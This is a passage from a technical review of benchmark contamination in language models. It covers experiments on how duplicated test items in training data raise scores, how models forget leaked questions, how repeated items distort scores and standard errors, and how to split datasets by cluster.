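ZebraLogic gave mostly null or negative results. Exact duplicates raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the duplicated half and 6.5 on the "held-out" half, but no semantic duplicates produced a clear gain. Making all three changes to the puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. The team suggests that the altered puzzles, and the teacher's reasoning about them, had become too different from the originals. The results are also harder to interpret because Olmo 3 Instruct had already trained on exact copies of about half the benchmark, so many "held-out" items weren't new to it. ARC-Challenge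 is a weak control for ZebraLogic because it asks science questions and contains no logic puzzles.

The MBPP results contradict the idea of shallow generalization. Exact duplicates raised scores by 16.6 points on the duplicated half of MBPP and 2.4 points on the other half, as expected from memorisation. Semantic duplicates raised scores by 7 to 9 points on both halves, but by 11.7 points on HumanEval, a different benchmark. The new solutions in the semantic duplicates had an explanatory comment above each line of code, which may have helped the model with programming in general. The standard errors on MBPP are around 3.4 points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

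### Four duplicates per 10,000 examples

A fine-tuning set made entirely of duplicates is unrealistic, so Spiesberger and colleagues repeated the MuSR experiment with a smaller share of duplicates. They used the rate they had estimated for MBPP, which was 4 duplicates of any given problem per 10,000 training examples.

The researchers started from three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The clean fine-tuning set had 10,000 ordinary examples from Olmo 3's data. In the second set, semantic duplicates replaced 500 of these examples, four for each of 125 mysteries. The third set used exact copies instead, again four of each mystery. The next table shows accuracy on the other 125 mysteries, which had no duplicates in any of the sets.

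| Model | Before | Clean, epoch 5 | Semantic, epoch 5 | Exact, epoch 5 | Clean, epoch 10 | Semantic, epoch 10 | Exact, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8 | 57.4 | 56.5 | 55.5 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1 | 56.4 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

At epoch 10, semantic duplicates had raised held-out accuracy by 9.9 to 11.4 points over the clean set, and accuracy on the duplicated mysteries by 13.2 to 16.9 points.

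The result for Olmo 3 is the least convincing. At epoch 5, there was no gain on held-out items. By epoch 10, the clean model had fallen from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for more than half of the 11.4-point gap between it and the model trained on semantic duplicates. Guessing scores 50% because each mystery has two suspects, so the clean model had lost nearly all of its earlier advantage over guessing. The model trained on duplicates scored only 5 points higher at epoch 10 than the clean model had at epoch 5. The difference between the two models at epoch 10 was statistically significant (p = 0.037), but the test compares answers to the same questions and doesn't account for variation between training runs.

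The results for the two Qwen models are better evidence, because their clean versions improved during training and the versions with semantic duplicates still scored significantly higher at both epoch 5 and epoch 10.

The amount of duplicated data is less clearly realistic. Each mystery had four duplicates per 10,000 examples, but the fine-tuning set included duplicates of all 125 mysteries, so duplicates of MuSR made up 5% of it. Training also went through that set ten times. The rate of four per 10,000 came from MBPP, which consists of simple tasks that programmers often write, and relied on the broad functional definition of a duplicate. The search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The experiment therefore fairly simulates a popular benchmark whose whole format has spread into fine-tuning data, but it probably overstates the effect on an obscure one.

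### Small models pretrained on copies of MATH

Leaked questions usually enter during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 34 to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, including its worked solutions.

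Models trained on 10 copies or fewer scored near the clean baseline, but at about 100 copies, scores rose sharply towards the maximum. The team then tested models on two altered versions of the questions, one with new wording and the same numbers, the other with new numbers and the same wording. Every model tested scored 0.04% or less on both versions, including models trained on 316 copies, so the whole gain had disappeared.

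The results on the reworded questions are strong evidence about small models. The correct answers stayed the same, and heavily contaminated models could produce them when they saw the original wording, so their memory evidently depended on that wording.

The result for changed numbers is much less conclusive, because clean models also scored about 0%. Models this small can hardly solve competition problems. Even if training on the copies had taught a model the first step of a typical solution, it would still get the final answer wrong, and its score would stay at zero. The experiment therefore can't rule out that a more capable model would learn part of a method from the same copies.

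Loss is more sensitive to leaked copies than the benchmark score is, because it can fall before a model gets any answer right. For each number of copies, Schaeffer and colleagues used the same kind of curve as Chudnovsky and colleagues to fit the loss on the test set. The curve's constant term, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, was 3.594 without copies and 0.035 with 316 copies. With a single copy, almost every model had a loss below 3.594. If a curve fitted to tiny models can be extended without limit, one copy lowered the loss more than unlimited training on clean text would. Even if it can't, the results show that a model can store something from a single copy long before its score changes.

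Far fewer copies can be enough to raise scores on a multiple-choice test. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that four copies of each question raised the accuracy of a 350-million-parameter model from 44.7% to 55.7%. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model was almost the same size and was trained on about the same amount of text per parameter, yet ten copies of MATH hardly raised its score. Multiple-choice scoring compares the probabilities of a few short options, so even weak memorization can change which one ranks highest, whereas on MATH the model has to write out a whole solution without straying from it.

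A model with a 99% chance of recalling each next token correctly would reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes a model choose less likely tokens more often. For their largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% at 400 tokens. A large drop in score at a higher temperature could therefore be a sign of memorised solutions, although clean models also lost about half their small scores.

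### Forgetting

Bordt and colleagues studied how long the effect of a leaked question lasts. They split questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into groups, inserted each group into the training data a different number of times, and held out a further 10,000 questions. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount called Chinchilla-optimal after the DeepMind model it was worked out for.

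| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Developers now usually train on much more text than this, and more text weakens the effect. When trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, the smallest model scored 18 points higher on questions copied 12 times than on held-out ones. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, its scores on the two sets were no longer distinguishable.

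Timing explains part of this. In another run, the team inserted all the copies early, between one and two times the Chinchilla amount, and then continued with clean text. At three times that amount, every group of questions still had an advantage. At seven times, even questions with 144 copies had none. This required new text. When the model instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, some memorization remained. Memorization was strongest when the copies were spread through training, stronger even than when they were clustered near the end.

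The effect also fades in a larger model. The team added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training. About 2 points remained on HellaSwag and PIQA, and the other two benchmarks showed no significant gain. Adjusted for size, a model with about a sixth as many parameters forgot at the same rate, which suggests that the number of training tokens needed to forget is proportional to the number of parameters.

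One mechanism is weight decay, since shrinking the parameters a little at each training step gradually erases old updates. If γ is the learning rate at each step and λ is the weight decay setting, the share of an update that remains after T steps is

(1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) … (1 − γ_Tλ).

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, about 5% of a training update's original contribution to the weights is left after 100,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot leaked questions faster than this calculation predicts. They applied it to published training settings and concluded that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten examples from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B those from the first 10%. These estimates are rough because an early example can also affect what the model learns later.

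Forgetting gives little protection against a leak near the end of training. Fine-tuning data comes after nearly all the general text, so little new text may follow it. The exact copies of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's data were in the model's final training stage.

Bordt and colleagues also looked for gains on questions that hadn't leaked. A heavily contaminated model scored over 97% on leaked questions but 42.2% on the 10,000 held-out questions, compared with 41.9% for a clean model. Each held-out score has a margin of about 1 point, which rules out a gain close to the 10 points found on MuSR. The team had first removed near-duplicates between the groups of questions, since these could have raised the held-out score. The accuracy of about 42% matches that of the smallest model in the table, so the finding may not apply to larger models.

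### Removing flagged documents

If leaked duplicates raise scores at the rate they normally occur in training data, removing them should lower a model's scores. *MultiSynt/MT* compares two versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of English web text, one with and one without the documents that an n-gram search had flagged. The two versions performed about equally on five benchmarks throughout training, and neither was consistently better.

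The search flagged only 34,969 of about 155 million documents, or 0.02%. Most of those were unrelated to the five benchmarks, as two thirds matched BoolQ, a separate set of yes-or-no questions. HellaSwag had 3,034 matches, but PIQA had two and OpenBookQA, a science test, had one, so removing them could hardly have changed the scores on those two benchmarks.

The filter treated a match as contamination only if the matching n-grams occurred fewer than ten times in the corpus. This rule avoids flagging common phrases, but it would also miss a benchmark question with ten or more copies, the kind most likely to affect a score. Paraphrases of benchmark questions would also have stayed in both versions of the corpus.

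The experiment also used about 170 tokens per parameter, more than eight times the Chinchilla ratio. Given the results on forgetting, a few scattered copies should have had little effect in such a run. *MultiSynt/MT* uses the comparison to argue that leakage doesn't explain why its translated data outperformed native web text. That argument is reasonable for exact copies in the English source text, at least on HellaSwag. But the experiment is only weak evidence about whether decontamination matters in general.

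### Why the results differ

The studies disagree most clearly about transfer, meaning whether training on duplicates helps models answer questions they haven't seen verbatim. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters learned to answer original questions by training on reworded versions, and in some cases also did better on questions with no duplicates in the training data. Small pretrained models showed neither effect. The experiments differ in several ways at once, and researchers have tested only some of the possible explanations for the disagreement.

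Exact copies clearly raise the scores of larger models more. Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, and four copies raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest's, at 1.6 billion parameters, by 20 points. The team left rewordings out of the experiments because they suspected that models this small couldn't make use of them. Gradient measurements by Kazdan and colleagues also suggest that the more capable a model is, the more similar the effects of rewordings and exact copies are.

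But model size can't be the whole explanation. In *Hubble*, pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrased MMLU questions didn't help it answer the originals. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a slightly smaller model on paraphrases of the same benchmark, and it scored 82.0%. Paraphrases were a tiny part of the general corpus used for pretraining in *Hubble*, whereas Yang and colleagues used them as the only fine-tuning data and repeated them 16 times.

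None of these studies gave the same model the same number of rewordings in pretraining and in fine-tuning, so their results don't separate the effect of training stage from the effect of the amount of duplicated data. Bordt and colleagues varied the number of exact copies and their position in pretraining, and both mattered. Semantic duplicates of MuSR raised scores by about 20 points when they made up the whole fine-tuning set and by 10 to 11 points when they made up 5% of it. That difference is consistent with an effect of amount, but the first experiment used a model that already followed instructions and the second used base models, which may also explain the difference.

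Spiesberger and colleagues directly tested only one explanation, the variety of the copies, by comparing 500 exact copies with 500 semantic duplicates. Olmo 3 improved on held-out mysteries only after training on the semantic duplicates, but the difference between the two sets wasn't significant (p = 0.084). For the Qwen models, exact copies worked about as well as semantic duplicates by epoch 10, and at epoch 5 they worked significantly better for Qwen3.5. So variety isn't necessary for transfer, at least on MuSR. In Yang and colleagues' HumanEval tests, the larger CodeLlama scored 48.2% after training on C translations and 67.1% after training on translations into five languages. Variety could explain the higher score, but so could the larger number of examples in the five-language dataset.

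Worked reasoning may matter more than any of these. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions with their correct answers, which a model can memorize but can't apply to much else. The MuSR duplicates included a strong model's full reasoning, and changing which model wrote it changed the result by about 4 points. Reasoning alone isn't enough, since MATH's worked solutions didn't help models that were too small to follow them. Fine-tuning a capable model on the same duplicates with and without the reasoning would show how much of the held-out gain comes from the leaked questions and how much from the reasoning.

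## Repeated items inside test sets and across random splits

A benchmark score can mislead even if no developer has trained on the benchmark, because the test set may contain the same item several times. Repeated items count more than others and make the score look more precise than it is. They also cause leakage when someone randomly splits a dataset into training and test sets.

### How repeats change a score

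Suppose a test has 900 distinct items plus 100 copies of one other item. A model that solves 60% of the 900 and also solves the repeated item gets 640 of 1,000 right, or 64%. With only one copy of the repeated item, it would get 541 of 901, or about 60%. A model that solves 60% of the 900 but fails the repeated item scores 54% on the full test, so one question can create a ten-point gap between two models of nearly equal ability.

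Allamanis gives a general formula:

score = (1 − d) × (score on distinct items) + d × (average score on surplus copies)

The share of the test set that consists of surplus copies is d, or 99/1,000 in the example. The distortion is d times the gap between the two scores on the right, so a few duplicates change the overall score little unless the model does much better or worse on them than on other items. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, audited TMMLU+, a collection of Taiwanese exam questions. They found 821 groups of duplicates covering 1,720 of its 23,072 rows. That makes 899 surplus copies, so d is 3.9%, and a 20-point gap would move the overall score by only 0.8 points.

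Raw exam papers contain far more repetition. When Huang and colleagues built their own benchmark from 15 years of national exams, 265,736 of the 629,343 questions they extracted were reprints of earlier ones. They matched questions by wording and answer options, ignoring the order of the options because examiners often reshuffle them.

Bordt and colleagues found repeats in all seven of the benchmarks they used to study forgetting. They joined each question to its correct answer, compared the resulting texts by edit distance, and removed one at random from each matching pair.

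| Benchmark | Portion used | Questions | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Validation | 3,269 | 409 | 13% |
| HellaSwag | Validation | 10,042 | 1,416 | 14% |
| MMLU | Test | 14,042 | 4,423 | 31% |
| PIQA | Training | 16,113 | 7,386 | 46% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | All | 5,197 | 2,568 | 49% |
| WinoGrande | Training | 40,398 | 21,944 | 54% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | Training | 33,410 | 29,756 | 89% |

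The team wanted no related questions left and filtered very aggressively, especially on Social IQa, so these counts are not estimates of true duplication. Edit distance also can't distinguish a duplicate from a changed instance, so WinoGrande's pairs with opposite answers could explain much of its 54%.

Some of the matches are clearly real. Two PIQA items are about how to close a cabinet, and the correct answers are "push the door shut" and "shut the door". A search across benchmarks removed another 49 questions. For example, ARC-Easy and MMLU both have a question about what a wave transfers (energy).

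Removing repeats isn't always right, because a test set should resemble the intended use. Allamanis gives the example of a tool that restores variable names in obfuscated code. Its users often submit the same copied libraries, so copies belong in its test set.

### Why related items add less information

If a model answers n independent items with accuracy p, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 items and 70% accuracy, that is 1.4 points. Related items are not independent, because a model that solves one is likely to solve the others.

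Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for clusters of m items:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance in item scores that lies between clusters. It is 0 if scores within a cluster are no more alike than scores from different clusters, and 1 if the model always gets either every item in a cluster right or every item wrong.

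With 1,000 items in clusters of four and ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 2.8, so the test is as informative as 1,000/2.8 = 357 independent items. The standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.4 points. Writing more variants of the same 250 questions would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of clusters divided by ρ, which is 417 here.

When clusters differ in size, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* suggests using the average size for m. That works if the sizes are similar, but it makes m far too small for the test with one item in 100 copies. The average cluster there has 1.1 items, which gives a design effect of at most 1.1. The correct m is the average size of the cluster containing a randomly chosen item, which is (900 × 1 + 100 × 100)/1,000 = 10.9. If the model answers every copy the same way, the standard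 error at 60% accuracy is 5.1 points, compared with 1.6 points after removing the copies.

Altered versions of a question can be almost as redundant as copies. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small maths model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of GSM8K questions from templates by changing names and numbers. The correlation within a template was about 0.74. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only 10, so a ten-point difference between two models on a 10-template test could easily be noise.

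*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on faults in industrial equipment, has 5,180 questions generated from 118 expert rules. It reports a correlation of 0.90 between results on questions from the same rule, which reduces the effective sample to about 130 and widens the 95% confidence interval from ±1.2 points, if questions were independent, to ±7.5. This correction is probably too large. At 75% accuracy, a correlation of 0.90 would require accuracy to vary between rules with a standard deviation of about 41 points, so for nearly every rule, models would have to answer all the questions correctly or all of them incorrectly. The measured standard deviation averaged 22 points, which implies a correlation nearer 0.24, an effective sample of roughly 450 and an interval of about ±4 points. The top models are still too close to rank. A test that treated each rule as one observation found no significant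 difference between the best two (p = 0.51).

### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors correct for related items without requiring a separate estimate of ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends them whenever a benchmark contains groups of related questions. For a large test, the formula amounts to this:

1. Subtract the model's average score from its score on each item.
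2. Add up these deviations within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add up the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of items.

At 70% accuracy, a correct answer deviates from the mean by 0.3 and a wrong one by −0.7. The deviations in a cluster of four correct answers sum to 1.2, so the cluster contributes 1.2² = 1.44, whereas four separate items would contribute 4 × 0.09 = 0.36. In a cluster with two right and two wrong, the deviations sum to −0.8, so the cluster contributes 0.64, compared with 1.16 for separate items. If the answers within clusters are unrelated, these differences cancel out on average and the result is the ordinary standard error.

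Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains maths problems in several languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
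| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the MGSM ratio gives a design effect of 3.5, so ten language versions of a problem provided about as much information as three independent problems. They provided more than ten exact copies would have, presumably because the models sometimes solved a problem in one language and failed it in another.

To compare two models on the same test, Miller applies the clustered formula to the difference between their scores on each item. This removes the variation from items that are easy or hard for both models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated design effects for these differences on MMLU-Pro, treating its 14 subjects as clusters. Across nine pairs of closely ranked models, the median correlation was 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject this gave a design effect of 1.88. For one pair the design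 effect was 31.5, because most of the gap between those models came from a few subjects.

Treating subjects as clusters is doubtful, though, because differences between subjects don't make the score less certain if every version of the test has the same mix of them. Qiu found that, on MATH-500, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between draws, but 99% of the time when the mix was fixed. Duplicates and shared templates do add uncertainty, since another version of the test would probably use other questions and templates.

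Clustering also makes little difference if items rarely repeat. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), clustering votes by prompt barely changed the standard errors for the Arena chatbot comparisons, because users seldom submitted the same prompt twice.

Clustered standard errors need many clusters. Qiu used a closely related method, computing intervals by resampling whole templates. With 10 templates of 10 problems each, these 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, coverage was 53% when tasks came from two code repositories and 0% when they came from one, because a single cluster contains no information about differences between clusters. Estimating ρ from separate data and widening ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect raised coverage to 93–98% on these concentrated tests. In simulations,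 Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) also found that clustered errors were too small on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate.

Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate clustered errors, but the user has to supply the clusters. A benchmark author who doesn't know about a duplicate will put its copies in different clusters and still get an error that is too small. Clustered errors also don't change the score. In the example with 100 copies, the model would still score 64%, but with a wider interval. Correcting the score requires keeping only one copy or averaging within each cluster first.

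### Leakage through random splits

Random splitting puts copies of the same item on both sides. Suppose that a fraction q of a dataset goes to the test set, and that a test item belongs to a cluster of m duplicates. Each of the other m − 1 copies also lands in the test set with probability q, so the chance that at least one lands in training is about

1 − q^(m−1).

If a random split puts 10% of the data in the test set (q = 10%), a test item with one duplicate has a 90% chance of having that duplicate in training. For a test item with two duplicates, the chance that at least one is in training is 99%. A larger test set lowers the risk, but even if it holds half the data, on average half of the test items with one duplicate will still have it in training.

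Allamanis calculated the share of test files with a near-duplicate in training for ten public code datasets, assuming that 40% of each went to the test set. The share ranged from 5.7% to 77.8%, although the creators of all ten had already tried to remove exact copies. The highest figure was for Concode, a dataset of single functions.

He then trained models on data with duplicates and scored each on the full test set and again after removing the test files that had a near-duplicate in the training set.

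| Task | With those files | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next token (accuracy) | 55.1% | 49.1% |
| Predicting the next token, names only (accuracy) | 17.7% | 8.6% |
| Naming variables (accuracy) | 55.0% | 34.4% |
| Naming functions (F1) | 51.0% | 44.7% |

Performance fell most on names, probably because they are hard to guess but easy to copy. The two versions of the test contain different files, so some of the gap may arise because duplicated files are simpler. But the gap in next-token accuracy grew as Allamanis enlarged the model, which suggests memorisation. A leaky split can therefore favour a larger model over a smaller one that generalises equally well.

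Drawing a new random split doesn't reliably keep duplicates from landing in both training and test data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found that 35.2% of test images and 35.4% of validation images had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. It concludes that re-partitioning can't solve the problem and that the duplicates must be removed. No split removes duplicates, and a random one can still separate them, but a split that keeps duplicates together would prevent this overlap between training and test data.

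### Splitting by cluster

To split by cluster, a developer can follow these steps:

1. Search the whole dataset for duplicates before splitting it.
2. Link every matching pair, and also link items with the same known source, such as a template, passage or author.
3. Treat each connected component as one cluster.
4. Assign whole clusters at random to training, validation or test until each has roughly the intended size.
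5. Search again for matches between the sets.

If a dataset has 1,000 items in 250 clusters of four duplicates, and 10% of the items are used for testing, a random split leaves 99.9% of test items with a duplicate in training. Splitting by cluster puts 25 whole clusters in the test set, so no test item has a duplicate in training. However, if the correlation within clusters is ρ = 0.6, those 100 test items give about as much information as 36 independent ones, so the developer may need a larger test set.

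The choice of links in step 2 matters as much as the search. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) linked images that were near-duplicates or had the same patient identifier, because different scans of one patient are also related. This produced 2,904 clusters for dividing the training data, the largest containing 64 images. The study kept the dataset's official test set so its results could be compared with others, even though 35.6% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training data. It also reported results on the 773 test images that had no duplicate or shared patient in the training data.

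Splitting a dataset by an obvious label, such as template or project, can still leave related items on both sides. Qiu first divided GSM-Symbolic by template, separately at each of three difficulty levels. But all the templates came from the same 100 GSM8K questions, and in each split between 28 and 37 of these questions ended up on both sides. Splitting by the original question removed the overlap. Allamanis found that keeping all files from one project together reduced the share of test files with a near-duplicate in training from 24.1% to 8.9% in a large Java dataset. Some duplicates remained because programmers also copy files between projects.

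The final search can find many matches even in a deduplicated corpus. *Wieszcz-XIX* removed near-duplicates with MinHash, then held out a random 1% of the documents from each source. The developer then measured the share of each held-out document's 5-word sequences that appeared anywhere in the training data. For 51 of the 2,944 documents, the share was at least 90%. Some of these were newspaper issues that had been catalogued under two library numbers. The two copies had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.75, just below the MinHash threshold of 0.8.

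The developer moved every document with containment of at least 50% back to training, then measured again because a moved document may overlap with one that is still held out. After three rounds, the highest containment was 49.5%, and 180 documents had moved, or about 6% of the sample. Some may have been false matches, in which the overlap consisted of common phrases from many unrelated documents.

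Splitting a dataset carefully does not keep its test samples out of other datasets' training sets. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) examined three collections of human ratings of image captions. Within each collection, at most 2.2% of the test samples were also in the training set. But the training set of one collection, Spica, contained 68.4% of the test samples of another, Polaris, with the same ratings. A developer who trains on Spica and tests on Polaris therefore has to compare the two collections before trusting the score.
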